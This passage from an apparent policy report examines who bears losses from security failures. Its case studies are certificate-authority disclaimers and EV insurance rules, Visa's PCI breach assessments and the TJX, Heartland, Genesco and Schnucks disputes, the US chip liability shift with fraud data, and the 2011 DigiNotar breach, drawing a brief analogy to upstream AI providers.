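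Most people ignored much plainer signals, such as security warnings. Arnbak and van Eijk cite a case at the New Zealand bank BankDirect in which 299 of 300 users dismissed one. In *The Inconvenient Truth about Web Certificates*, Vratonjic, Freudiger and colleagues (2011) examined the million most popular websites and found that only 16% of those offering encryption used certificates properly. The usual fault was a certificate that did not match the site's name. Browsers warn about such mismatches, so many of the warnings users saw came from honest but badly configured sites. This experience may have taught them to ignore warnings.

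Roosa doubted that the agreements bound anyone, because users neither saw nor accepted them, but no published court decision seemed to have tested the question. He thought the agreements might even help a user argue that the CA owed them a duty of care, because they describe the user as someone who relies on the CA and will suffer if it makes a mistake. One reader replied that a user would still have to prove that the CA, rather than the thief or a careless website, had caused the loss. That seems a serious obstacle, and the loss is usually a pure economic loss as well, so users may often have no claim even without a disclaimer.

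### Warranties and insurance

CAs also sold certificates with warranties, some advertised at hundreds of thousands of dollars. VeriSign's NetSure plan protected its customers, the website owners, while some rivals promised to pay visitors. A visitor's warranty typically applied if the CA issued a certificate to the wrong party and the visitor lost money in a card payment as a result.

Few losses would have met those conditions. A CA made no mistake if it issued a valid certificate to a swindler for a domain name the swindler owned. If a thief impersonated a shop with a certificate from another CA, the warranty advertised on the real shop's site did not apply. An American who paid by credit card could already recover everything above $50 from the issuer, which left little to claim. No payment to a visitor appears to be publicly documented. CAs may have settled some claims in private, but the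 narrow terms are enough to explain why no payments are known.

The industry's own rules were strictest for extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA checks the organization behind a site as well as its control of the domain name. The guidelines, written by the CA/Browser Forum, a body of CAs and browser vendors, let a CA limit its liability, but not to less than $2,000 per certificate for each website owner or relying party. The insurance clause, as quoted in inza.blog's *CAB Forum summary of Insurance requirements for EV Trust Service Providers* (2017), required at least $2 million of general liability cover and $5 million of professional liability cover, which had to include claims for errors or neglect in issuing EV certificates.

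Some members thought even this was too much. In a ballot published by the CA/Browser Forum (2014), Kirk Hall of the security firm Trend Micro proposed replacing the fixed sums with whatever insurance the law of the CA's home country required, "if any". The ballot failed, and the same sums were in force in 2017. The Forum has since revised its *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* several times, up to version 2.0.4 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), so the current sums may differ.

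General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so victims of fraud would have to rely on the $5 million policy. At the $2,000 minimum, 2,500 claims would exhaust it, and a busy shop may have that many customers in a day. The policy also pays only when the CA is legally liable. One commenter on Roosa's post, who had written about auditing CAs, argued that the insurance is mostly marketing because CAs expect to owe the public nothing. Roosa asked several CAs for copies of their policies to check the insurer, the amounts and the terms, but they refused.

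### Liability dumping and the uninsurable internet

Critics call these arrangements "liability dumping" because the firms in the chain push the losses from their own failures onto people who cannot prevent them. Anderson made a similar complaint against the British banks. A CA decides whom to certify and runs the systems that a thief would have to fool, so under Calabresi's test it is the obvious party to pay for a false certificate, and the visitor is about the worst choice.

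The commenter who had dismissed the insurance as marketing defended the disclaimers in an article on auditing. He called zero liability to the general public "the only sane choice", because one class action over a phishing attack could make a CA liable to the whole internet. For example, if a CA charged $100 for a shop's certificate and 100,000 customers each lost $500 to an impostor, the losses would be $50 million, as much as the CA would earn from 500,000 certificates. An insurer would struggle to set a premium because the CA does not know how many people visit the shop or what they spend there, whereas an acquirer at least knows the shop's card takings.

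Roosa answered that the catastrophe might exist only in theory, and that excusing CAs from all liability would weaken the incentives of the parties best placed to prevent false certificates. The insurance problem is real, but it only rules out unlimited liability. Utah's reliance limits, the directive's transaction limits and the $2,000 floor for EV certificates all gave insurers a figure to start from, though none limited the number of claims. Shavell's analysis implies that a capped rule can still make a firm careful if liability depends on negligence and the cap is not too low. On that reasoning the directive had the best design of the three, because it also spared victims from having to prove what happened inside the issuer.

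There is little evidence that presumed fault made issuers more careful. DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority that hackers breached in 2011, sold qualified certificates under that rule and website certificates without it, but ran both on the same badly protected network.

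## Card networks, 2004 to 2021: breach assessments and the chip liability shift

After 2004 the card networks used their shared rulebook, which the web lacked, to make firms pay for weak security. When thieves stole card numbers from a shop or a payment processor, the networks billed that firm's acquirer for the issuers' losses, and the acquirer passed the bill, known as an assessment, on to the firm. From October 2015 the networks in the United States also moved the cost of counterfeit cards from issuers to merchants that had not installed chip terminals. Economists have measured the effects of this chip liability shift, but most of the evidence on assessments comes from settlements and lawsuits.

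### The PCI standard

Whether a firm owes an assessment depends on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the networks introduced in 2004. The standard has 12 requirements, according to the legal news service Out-Law. These include keeping card data behind a firewall and giving each person who uses a firm's systems a separate login. Under Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2024), the standard applies to any firm that stores, processes or transmits card data, or can reach the systems that do.

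Visa enforces the standard through acquirers. Its rules make each acquirer responsible for its merchants' compliance and allow Visa to fine an acquirer whose merchant does not comply. The acquirer's contract requires the merchant to meet the standard and, usually, to repay whatever the networks charge.

### How Visa calculates an assessment

Until October 2006, an issuer seeking compensation had to send Visa extensive paperwork and could wait up to 32 months, according to CU Times' *Visa tightening security gaps issuers to receive money for reissuing costs* (2006). Visa then began to calculate compensation automatically from the fraud that issuers reported. InfoLawGroup's *VISA Phases Out the Account Data Compromise Recovery (ADCR) Process* (2013) and the court papers in a lawsuit by the retailer Genesco describe how the process worked:

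1. Issuers report fraud on their customers' cards, and Visa looks for a shop where all the customers had paid.
2. The shop hires an investigator from an approved list, who works out when the thieves had access and which PCI requirements the shop had broken.
3. Visa sends the issuers a list of the accounts at risk.
4. Visa checks that the theft is large enough to qualify and that a PCI violation could have allowed it.
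5. Visa adds up two amounts. One is a portion of the issuers' losses on counterfeit copies of the cards, which comes from a formula. The other is a fixed sum per card for the cost of replacing cards.
6. Visa collects the total from the acquirer and pays it to the issuers. The acquirer then claims it from the shop.

Visa has raised both the minimum size of theft that triggers an assessment and the amount assessed per card, most recently in changes that Alston & Bird (2015) summarized.

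| Rules in force | Minimum number of accounts | Minimum total claim | Sum per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| May 2012 | 15,000 | $150,000 | $2.50 |
| July 2015 | 30,000 | $300,000 | $2.65, $3.85 or $6 for large, medium and small issuers, plus $1 for a chip card |

Suppose thieves copy 200,000 magnetic-stripe cards from a shop. Large issuers supplied half of the cards, and medium-sized and small issuers supplied a quarter each. The per-card part of the bill is $757,500 at the 2015 rates, compared with $500,000 at the 2012 rate and $200,000 at the rate before that. If the recoverable fraud under Visa's formula is $1 million, the acquirer owes $1,757,500 in total.

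This is a form of negligence rule, since a shop that meets the standard should owe nothing, and it suits Varian's weakest-link case. However, Visa has to prove only that the violation could have caused the theft. Visa also decides whether the rule applies and hears any appeal.

Because of the minimum sizes, a shop that loses 29,000 card numbers has owed nothing under this programme since 2015, although Visa can still fine its acquirer. Ignoring small thefts saves administrative work, but it also removes the programme's threat of liability for the many small shops that are unlikely to have security staff.

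### What TJX and Heartland paid

TJX, an American clothing retailer, disclosed in January 2007 that thieves had broken into its payment systems. The theft may have exposed more than 94 million accounts. Finextra's *TJX settles with Visa* reported that the company would pay Visa's issuers up to $40.9 million. In a securities filing, TJX offered MasterCard's issuers up to $24 million more. Banker & Tradesman's *TJX Cos. completes settlement with banks affected by breach* reported that the banks accepting the offers had issued about 95% of the affected Visa accounts and 99.5% of the affected MasterCard accounts. Banks that accepted the MasterCard offer gave up the right to sue TJX and its acquirers.

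TJX's two settlements come to about 69 cents for each account that may have been exposed. In 2015, Visa put the cost of replacing one card at $2.65 or more. The comparison is rough because issuers do not replace every card at risk, but TJX probably paid for only part of the harm.

Visa had also fined TJX's acquirer, Fifth Third, for failing to ensure that TJX met the PCI standard. Digital Transactions reported that, as part of the settlement, Visa agreed to suspend up to $225,000 of pending fines and to rescind a $500,000 fine for an "egregious violation". One reason was to leave more money for the issuers. Visa evidently put compensating issuers ahead of punishing the acquirer.

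Heartland Payment Systems is the closer parallel to an upstream AI provider, because it processed payments for many merchants who could not inspect its security. After criminals broke into its systems in 2008, Heartland agreed to pay Visa's issuers up to $60 million (Visa, *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*). Visa (2010) reported that the issuers of more than 97% of eligible cards had accepted. Digital Transactions' *Heartland, MasterCard Forge a $41 Million Data-Breach Settlement* reports a further $41.4 million for MasterCard's issuers and $3.54 million for American Express. MasterCard had also fined the banks that sponsored Heartland's access to the network, and Heartland's chief executive said the fine made up more than half of the company's first $12.6 million in costs (IT Pro, *Mastercard issued Heartland with heavy fine for 'failure'*).

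Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems* records $139.4 million in accrued breach costs, of which insurers had covered about $30 million. The total was more than three times the company's 2008 profit of $41.8 million, and the company lost $51 million in 2009. It survived and paid, so it was not judgment-proof in Shavell's terms, and a processor of that size had good reason to fear another breach.

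Issuers could refuse a settlement they thought too small. After its 2013 data breach, Target offered MasterCard's issuers $19 million, but the deal collapsed because too few banks accepted it. Three months later, Target agreed to pay Visa's issuers up to $67 million, according to Fortune's *Target reaches $67 million agreement with Visa over data breach* (2015).

### Genesco v. Visa

Genesco, a retailer with 2,440 stores, challenged the breach assessment system itself. According to *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2014), an intruder with an address in Belarus logged in through a supplier's account in December 2009 and installed software that copied card data on its way to the banks for approval. The software ran for a year. Visa charged Wells Fargo and Fifth Third $13,298,900, which the two banks collected from Genesco.

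The investigator, Trustwave, found that Genesco had failed three of the 12 PCI requirements and that each failure had contributed to the theft. A Visa employee who reviewed the report disagreed about the firewall requirement but agreed about the other two. Genesco said it had met the standard all along. It also argued that reboots of its servers had overwritten the files in which the intruder collected card data. The two banks dropped their appeal to Visa because Visa would not give them information they had requested and they thought the process favoured Visa.

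Genesco took over the banks' claims and sued Visa in March 2013. That July the judge refused to dismiss two of the claims, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Genesco Wins One, Loses One in Its Case Challenging PCI DSS Fines* (2013) explains. Under California law, Visa's contracts could be unfair if Visa had imposed the charges without a factual basis, and the assessment could be an unenforceable penalty if it bore no relation to the issuers' actual losses. In November he refused to decide the case in Genesco's favour before the two sides exchanged evidence.

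In its results for the year to January 2017, Genesco reported an $8.9 million gain on its intrusion costs from a litigation settlement. The gain equals two-thirds of the assessment, and the settlement was presumably with Visa. If so, the case ended without a ruling on whether the assessment was a penalty.

The dispute also matters for interpreting PCI compliance rates. Assessors judge compliance at one point in time, and here an approved investigator and Visa's own reviewer disagreed on one requirement after reviewing the same evidence. A rising share of compliant merchants could mean better security or more lenient assessors. It also could not show how much of the change breach assessments caused, because merchants faced fines, contract terms and bad publicity at the same time. TJX reported full compliance after its breach, but by then it had many reasons to spend on security.

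### Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets

Unlike Genesco, which complained that a network had charged too much, the four banks in the Seventh Circuit's *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (2018) complained that the networks had recovered too little. Hackers broke into the grocery chain Schnucks in December 2012 and took data on about 2.4 million cards. Schnucks learned of the theft on March 14, 2013, and announced it on March 30. The banks estimated that thieves may have taken data on more than 300,000 of the cards between those dates.

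The networks assessed Schnucks just over $1.5 million, or about 63 cents per card. The banks estimated their losses, including staff time and lost fees, in the tens of millions of dollars. They sued Schnucks directly for negligence, although they had no contract with it.

The court dismissed the claims under the economic loss rule, which usually bars businesses that have allocated their risks by contract from suing each other in negligence for purely financial losses. The banks and Schnucks had both joined the card system voluntarily, so the court treated them as linked by a series of contracts. It reasoned that the firms handling the data could prevent breaches at the lowest cost and already paid for them under the card networks' rules.

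That reasoning is weaker on deterrence than on contract law. The judges conceded that the contracts before them did not fully show how reimbursement worked, but wrote that "what matters is not the details of the remedies but their existence". The details do matter for deterrence, because a partial payment works like a liability cap. Schnucks did not pay the full $1.5 million because another federal court had held that its contract limited its share, so its processor and acquirer had to cover part of the bill.

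The reasoning also depends on the card system's contracts, so it does not settle what someone outside such a system could claim. CU Times (2018) reported that the First and Third Circuits had reached similar results. The Fifth Circuit had let banks pursue a negligence claim against Heartland because the record did not show what remedies the contracts gave them. Minnesota and Washington had already passed laws requiring reimbursement in some cases, and Nevada exempts PCI DSS-compliant firms from liability unless they are grossly negligent.

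Courts have disagreed on whether merchants must pay the assessments. Spec's, a chain of Texas liquor stores, lost data on more than 550,000 cards. Its processor, First Data, withheld $6.2 million of the chain's card takings to cover the assessments, according to Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor*. Manatt's *Cincinnati Court Rules Against Merchant Services Company Over Data Breach Fines* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against First Data, which left the processor with the cost. Orrick (2021) describes a case with the opposite result, in which a hospitality company had to repay its bank even without proof that the thieves had used any card data. The difference matters because a processor can choose its merchants and write better contracts, but it cannot secure their networks.

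### The chip liability shift

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes copied data nearly useless at a chip terminal. Europe and Canada moved to chips years before the United States. Britain began in 2002 and had almost finished by 2006. The United States had no government mandate, so the networks used liability rules to encourage the switch, announcing in 2011 and 2012 that the rules would change on October 1, 2015.

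The table shows who pays when someone uses a counterfeit card in a shop.

| | Merchant has a chip terminal | Merchant has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Issuer has put a chip on the card** | Issuer | Merchant |
| **Issuer has not put a chip on the card** | Issuer | Issuer |

Issuers had generally paid in all four combinations of card and terminal, and the shift changed only the case of a chip card used at a shop without a chip terminal. An issuer that sent out chip cards could now pass on its losses at those shops, and a shop could end its liability by installing a chip terminal. Visa applied the rule only to counterfeit cards, while MasterCard, American Express and Discover also shifted losses on lost and stolen cards to the side with weaker security.

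A liability shift works only if the liable party can adopt the required security measure in time. Merchants had to get their chip terminals certified after installing them, and many small and medium-sized shops were still waiting for certification when the deadline passed. They paid for counterfeit fraud even though they had bought the equipment. Visa responded in July 2016 by barring chargebacks for counterfeit purchases under $25, and that October it limited issuers to ten counterfeit chargebacks per account.

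In *B & R Supermarket, Inc. v. Visa, Inc.* (2016), two merchants sued the networks, several card-issuing banks and EMVCo, the company the networks own to manage the chip standard. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed some claims and let others proceed.

### Merchants' losses in the first year

Hayashi and colleagues compared their chargeback data for the year to September 2014 with data from the first year after the shift. They broke down the figures by type of shop and by whether the terminal had read a chip, and counted a chargeback as the merchant's loss unless the merchant had successfully contested it. The data covered just over 20% of Visa and MasterCard signature payments in the earlier period and about 30% in the later one, and the participating processors were not all the same in both.

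The figures below are merchants' fraud losses in cents per $100 of in-person sales.

| Type of merchant | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2015–16, magnetic stripe only | Share of sales by chip, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department and clothing stores | 1.4 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 32% |
| Grocery and drug stores | 0.5 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 46% |
| Restaurants | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 13% |
| Travel | 3.3 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 18% |
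| Petrol stations | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1% |
| All merchants | 1.0 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 26% |

Merchants' losses on in-person fraud rose more than sixfold. They lost only 0.02 cents per $100 on purchases that used the chip, because issuers are generally liable for fraud on those. At the loss rates for magnetic-stripe purchases, a department store with $10 million a year in such sales would have lost about $25,000, and a restaurant with the same sales would have lost about $3,000.

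The stores with the most to lose generally adopted chips faster, which suggests that potential losses influenced their decisions. But the pattern is not exact, since grocers lost half as much as department stores on magnetic-stripe payments and used chips more. Processors may also have certified large merchants first. Potential losses and the order of certification could each explain part of the gap between a supermarket chain and a restaurant.

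Most of the rise in merchants' losses was a transfer of existing fraud losses. The Federal Reserve estimated total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments, whoever paid for it, and found no increase over the same period. Petrol stations are harder to explain this way, because their losses quadrupled even though the networks had given them until October 2020 to install chip readers at the pump. Hayashi and colleagues think criminals were exploiting the stripe while they still could. Some of the measured rise at petrol stations may also be due to the two samples coming from partly different processors. If so, the same problem would affect the other rows.

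PIN payments suggest that chips were not the only way to cut these losses. On magnetic-stripe purchases, fraud chargebacks were below 0.02 cents per $100 for debit cards used with a PIN, compared with 11 cents per $100 for purchases without one. Chargebacks leave out fraud that issuers absorb, so the comparison shows only that PINs protected merchants.

### Adoption and total fraud to 2021

The liability shift brought chips into wide use in the United States. The share of in-person credit card sales made by chip rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*. Ordinary debit cards rose similarly, and prepaid cards reached 60%. Western Europe was close to 100% by then. The American case shows that a liability rule can bring about a costly change without a legal mandate, although the national programmes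 in Britain and France took only about four years.

Its effect on fraud is much less clear. Hayashi's figures cover only debit cards from the larger banks that report to the Federal Reserve, and she had to estimate how sales on those cards divided between in-person and remote payments. She separates networks that traditionally checked a signature (Visa, MasterCard and Discover) from networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally used a PIN, such as STAR and NYCE. Counterfeit fraud, in cents per $100 of in-person sales, changed as follows.

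| Type of debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionally signature | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Traditionally PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

On the signature networks, counterfeit fraud fell by about a quarter in two years and then rose back to its original level. On the PIN networks, it roughly halved over the whole period. In Australia and France, the rate was around 0.1 cents in 2021.

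Hayashi suggests that skimming is part of the explanation. Criminals attach a device to a cash machine, terminal or petrol pump to copy cards, then make counterfeits with deliberately damaged chips. Shops without chip readers accept these cards, and chip terminals may read the magnetic stripe instead.

Skimming also exposes a weakness in how the two rules work together. If a thief copies cards at a petrol pump and uses the copies elsewhere, the chip rule puts the loss on either the shop that accepted the counterfeit or the card's issuer. The pump's owner would pay for the stolen data only through a breach assessment, and one skimmer is unlikely to reach the 30,000-account threshold. Delaying the deadline for pumps until 2020 therefore probably cost other shops and issuers money, as well as leaving the pumps open to counterfeits.

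A chip does not stop a thief from using a stolen card unless the card also requires a PIN. American credit cards with chips required only a signature, and that requirement ended in 2018. Fraud on lost and stolen debit cards rose on the signature networks from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.5 cents in 2021, compared with 1.6 cents on the PIN networks in 2021. Total in-person fraud on the signature networks rose from 10.1 cents in 2017 to 14.9 cents in 2021, while on the PIN networks it fell from 6.5 to 3.7 cents.

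### Fraud online

Thieves can still use a stolen card number online, where no terminal reads the chip. Between 2015 and 2016, total fraud rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100 on remote credit card payments and from 14.7 to 17.8 cents on remote debit payments. The timing fits fraud moving from shops to remote payments. But merchants' losses on remote signature debit payments had already risen from 10.2 cents in 2013 to 11.9 cents in 2015, mostly before the new rule could have had any effect.

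The merchant data are mixed. Remote fraud losses rose from 12.1 to 17.0 cents at department stores but fell from 14.2 to 10.8 cents for all merchants together. Hayashi and colleagues distrust the overall fall because their sample contained too few online sales. Chargebacks also exclude much online fraud, since merchants often refund customers who complain to them directly. Such refunds made up 72% of online merchants' fraud losses in 2015, according to an industry survey that Hayashi and colleagues cite.

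Card fraud had also shifted to remote payments in other countries. In *What you will pay for a more secure credit card*, Columbia University cybersecurity researcher Benjamin Dean (2015) reported that remote payments accounted for 46% of card fraud in the European payments area in 2008 and 66% in 2013. He also found that remote fraud had grown by 40% to 100% in the three years after Australia, Canada and Britain adopted chips. Online shopping was growing too, so chips were not the only cause. European law later required stronger checks on online payments.

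### Whether the rules favoured banks

The law professor Adam Levitin has objected that card networks write fraud rules to suit banks. Dean made a similar case about chips on the day the American shift took effect. He cited an estimate of $8.65 billion for the changeover and predicted that issuers would save between $342 million and $797 million a year on in-person fraud. Even at the higher figure, the savings would take 11 years to cover the cost. Merchants would bear much of that cost, along with the extra fraud online. They already paid issuers an interchange fee, typically 1% to 2% of each sale, which Dean put at $45 billion or more a year in total, compared with $6.4 billion of fraud. Networks had cut the fee in other countries to encourage merchants to install terminals, but Dean saw no sign of that in the United States.

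The fraud figures support the part of this objection about who paid. On the signature debit networks in 2021, merchants lost 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person sales, issuers 4.3 cents and cardholders 2.5 cents. Issuers' losses had fallen since the shift, even though total fraud had risen. The shift would be easier to defend as a rule that simply placed losses on whoever could prevent them most cheaply if total fraud had fallen.

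However, merchants could generally avoid the new liability for counterfeit fraud by installing working chip terminals, which returned those losses to the issuer. On the PIN networks, merchants' losses rose at first but fell after 2017, and issuers still lost more than merchants in 2021. The banks that sued Schnucks complained that the networks' breach assessments had recovered too little for them, which also counts against a simple account of banks writing their own rules.

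The objection is strongest on PINs. Only the networks and issuers, not shops or cardholders, could make an American credit card require one. The chip rule gave them little reason to do so, because it penalized merchants for lacking chip readers but left most issuers free to skip the PIN. Issuers did bear many of the resulting losses on lost and stolen cards. But they earned money on every sale, and may have judged that slower checkouts would cost them more in fees than the fraud did.

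Cardholders' losses rose on both kinds of debit network between 2011 and 2021, although neither the law nor the networks' rules on consumer losses changed. Hayashi suggests that more customers may have reported fraud late, or that issuers may have become stricter about refunds, but she has no data to tell which.

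## DigiNotar, 2011: who bore the losses when a certificate authority failed

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other well-known names. By late September the firm was bankrupt. Card networks link their participants through a chain of contracts, but no such chain connected DigiNotar to most of the people its failure hurt.

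DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold ordinary website certificates, qualified certificates for signing documents, and government certificates for state services such as vehicle registration. VASCO, an American company that makes login devices for banks, bought DigiNotar in January 2011.

### The break-in and the weeks of silence

*Black Tulip*, the forensic report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first intrusion to 17 June 2011. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers and moved into the office network. The servers that issued certificates had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through machines they already controlled. The intruder tried to issue false certificates from 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

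The intruder needed more than control of the servers to issue certificates, because DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module and an employee had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN. The intruder could use only keys that staff had left active. DigiNotar had no records of when its staff activated keys, but logs on some servers show that keys were automatically signing routine lists, so those keys must have been active.

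On 19 July an automatic check that compared certificates with the office records began working again after being out of order. It revealed certificates that nobody had ordered. Staff revoked them, found more over the next eight days and called in an outside security firm. On 28 July they learned that someone in Iran had checked the validity of a false certificate. They believed they had contained the problem, and DigiNotar made no public announcement.

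They had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com. In August someone used it against people in Iran, most likely in this way:

1. The attacker planted false entries in the internet's address directories, so that a request for a Google page went to an impostor's computer.
2. The impostor presented the false certificate. Browsers accepted it because DigiNotar was on their lists of trusted authorities.
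3. Many browsers then asked DigiNotar's own server whether the certificate was still valid. The server had no record of a revocation, so it returned no warning.
4. The user saw an apparently secure Google page and may have typed a password into it.

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum a warning from Chrome, which applies an extra check to Google's own certificates. The Dutch government's computer emergency team heard of the problem from its German counterpart and contacted DigiNotar the next day, and DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate the same day. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* dates the company's public announcement to 30 August, six weeks after its staff had found the first false certificates.

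Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates for 53 names. That is a minimum, because the intruder had deleted or altered records on the servers. The intruder could also have made copies of genuine certificates that differed only in the key, so nobody could still rely on any certificate from the affected servers.

### The state takes over

On 2 September Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached the server for qualified and government certificates. At 1 a.m. on 3 September the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced on television that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar. Most browser makers that still trusted the firm then stopped doing so. Also on 3 September, a director acting for the state took charge of the firm's operations under a power of attorney from its board.

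Arnbak and van Eijk argue that this takeover had no basis in law. VASCO does not seem to have resisted it, and Plasterk (2013), a later interior minister, told parliament that VASCO had apparently also favoured bringing in a ministry official. The state arranged for Microsoft to delay removing DigiNotar from its trusted list, which Dutch public bodies relied on, so that public services could keep running while agencies found new suppliers. The delay spared DigiNotar's customers a sudden outage but left Windows users exposed to any undiscovered false certificates.

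The telecoms regulator, OPTA, supervised DigiNotar's qualified certificates but not its website certificates. It ended the firm's registration on 14 September. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day. Its bankruptcy trustee challenged OPTA's decision, but the Rotterdam district court ruled that OPTA could give a provider time to repair its faults only if the reliability of its certificates was not in doubt (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013). The reliability of DigiNotar's certificates was in doubt, so OPTA had to end the registration at once.

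### Poor security and a valid audit certificate

DigiNotar's physical security was excellent, but its network security was much weaker. To reach the certificate servers in person, an employee had to pass a series of locked doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad. On the network, software was out of date, the certificate servers had no virus protection, and one weak password gave access to all of them. The logs were stored on the same servers, where an intruder could edit them.

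DigiNotar had nonetheless passed its audits. The accounting firm PwC certified it against the European standard for qualified certificates on 1 November 2010, less than eight months before the break-in. Under Dutch law, a valid certification of this kind created a presumption that the firm met the legal requirements. After the breach, OPTA concluded that DigiNotar's security would have fallen short of those requirements even without the break-in. PwC withdrew its certification on 21 September 2011, citing the bankruptcy.

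According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, a court in Amsterdam found that security experts had also given the owners a more specific warning in 2009, about unencrypted passwords and weaknesses in old versions of DotNetNuke, a program for running websites. The directors made no improvements. Two years later, the outside firm that DigiNotar called in found that the intruder had exploited a known flaw in DotNetNuke to take over one of the web servers.

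Anderson observed that British banks bought security equipment they could point to in court, and this may apply to DigiNotar too. An auditor can see a hand scanner and read a written procedure in an afternoon, but has to test the network to learn whether it is safe. The comparison is only suggestive, because there is no evidence of why DigiNotar spent its money as it did.

### People in Iran and the impersonated sites

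When victims' browsers checked whether a certificate was valid, DigiNotar's server logged the requests, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 different internet addresses in the log. About 95% were in Iran, and most of the others they sampled belonged to services that disguise a user's location. Media reports often described this as 300,000 people, but the number of people could be much higher or lower because several users can share one address and one user can appear under several. Some older browsers also never sent such requests, and the attacker could have blocked or faked them.

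The Iranian internet users whose traffic was exposed to interception probably lost the most, and no payment to any of them is publicly known. The EU's cybersecurity agency reported that some experts thought the lives of Iranian activists were at risk, which Arnbak and van Eijk say nobody can confirm or deny. A claim for compensation would have had almost no chance of success. The presumption of fault in the EU's Electronic Signatures Directive did not cover website certificates, for which authorities routinely disclaimed liability. Most victims had lost privacy rather than money, and each would have had to prove that the attacker had intercepted their own traffic. DigiNotar's log of certificate status requests might have helped, but only internet providers could match its addresses to customers. Four Iranian networks accounted for 60% of the requests, and the evidence indicated that the intruder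 was also in Iran.

Google and the other impersonated companies and agencies bore their own costs of warning users and blocking certificates, and none is publicly known to have brought a claim against DigiNotar either. They had not chosen DigiNotar as a supplier, so they had no contract to sue on. Google had protected itself beforehand by building the extra check into Chrome, but this did not protect users of other browsers.

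### The Dutch state and DigiNotar's customers

According to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the Dutch justice and security inspectorate, many public and private organizations worked intensively for almost two weeks to keep essential data traffic from failing. Any claim against DigiNotar for the cost of this work would have been against a bankrupt firm. The state was also DigiNotar's customer, and it depended on the firm so heavily that investigators could not examine two systems because the tax office needed them running. In August 2012 tax advisers could still file returns using DigiNotar certificates.

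Notaries and bailiffs used DigiNotar's qualified certificates to register deeds with the land registry. Their professional bodies asked a court in The Hague to let them keep using the old certificates until they had new ones. The court refused on 27 September, and DigiNotar's certificates became invalid the next day. Customers had to pay for replacements, and any claim for a refund or lost business was against DigiNotar's bankrupt estate.

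### Creditors

There was little in that estate to share. VASCO's *Form 8-K* (2011) shows that, of the €10 million purchase price, €3.7 million was for the shares of DigiNotar and a small sister firm. The other €6.3 million was for the intellectual property, which went to another company in the VASCO group. When DigiNotar failed eight months later, its creditors therefore had no claim on the technology. The arrangement does not suggest that VASCO expected a failure, because its general policy was to keep its intellectual property in two subsidiaries, one Swiss and one American.

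According to VASCO's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its former subsidiary DigiNotar owed the group about $1.4 million, and the group owed DigiNotar about $1.3 million. VASCO hoped to offset the two debts. If the trustee agreed, VASCO would recover nearly everything it was owed, while outside creditors would share whatever was left.

The trustee's case against OPTA was one of the few ways to find more money, because a ruling that the regulator had acted unlawfully might have supported a claim for damages. The trustee argued that Fox-IT was not independent and that its interim findings were too tentative. The court rejected both arguments, noting that DigiNotar itself had hired Fox-IT.

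### VASCO and the previous owners

VASCO recorded a loss of $6.1 million on DigiNotar in 2011, a quarter of the $24.3 million profit it made on the rest of its business. About $4.7 million of the loss, after tax, was a write-down of goodwill and other assets it had acquired in January. It also spent $1.1 million after tax on professional fees. VASCO itemized $4.5 million of the total, and the items do not include compensation to users or customers. It kept the acquired technology, which it had valued at $7.6 million, and planned to use it in other products. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about the hack but, as of early 2012, had not accused VASCO of anything.

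Shareholders may have lost much more. VASCO's shares stood at $12.45 at the end of June 2011 and never rose above $8.95 in the last quarter, a fall of at least $130 million in market value. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to DigiNotar, because stock markets in general fell that August and VASCO's shares had risen sharply earlier in the year. Over the whole year they fell 20%, compared with 3% for the group of similar companies VASCO compares itself with.

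VASCO could pursue the previous owners because it had a contract with them. They had guaranteed in the sale of the shares that DigiNotar had taken all reasonable steps to secure its systems. VASCO claimed about €12 million from them in late 2012, including more than €7 million for the profits it expected to lose up to the end of 2014. The court in Amsterdam held that the sellers had broken the guarantee and ordered their holding company to repay at least the price of the shares with interest. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, gives that price as €3.7 million, while Computable gives both that figure and €3.4 million. VASCO would need separate proceedings to claim anything more.

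The owners' lawyer said they disagreed with the ruling and were considering an appeal. VASCO had also expected to recover about €1.4 million that the parties had set aside in case DigiNotar missed its profit target. VASCO's *Form 10-Q* for mid-2016 shows that the assets left over from DigiNotar fell from $2.2 million in September 2013 to $4,000 by the end of 2015. By then VASCO had collected, settled or written off nearly everything still on its books from the affair.

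The guarantee put part of the loss on the people who had ignored the 2009 warning, roughly in line with Calabresi's test. But the money was owed to the company that had bought DigiNotar, and no one had given a similar guarantee to the people whose traffic the attacker intercepted.

### Bankruptcy as a penalty

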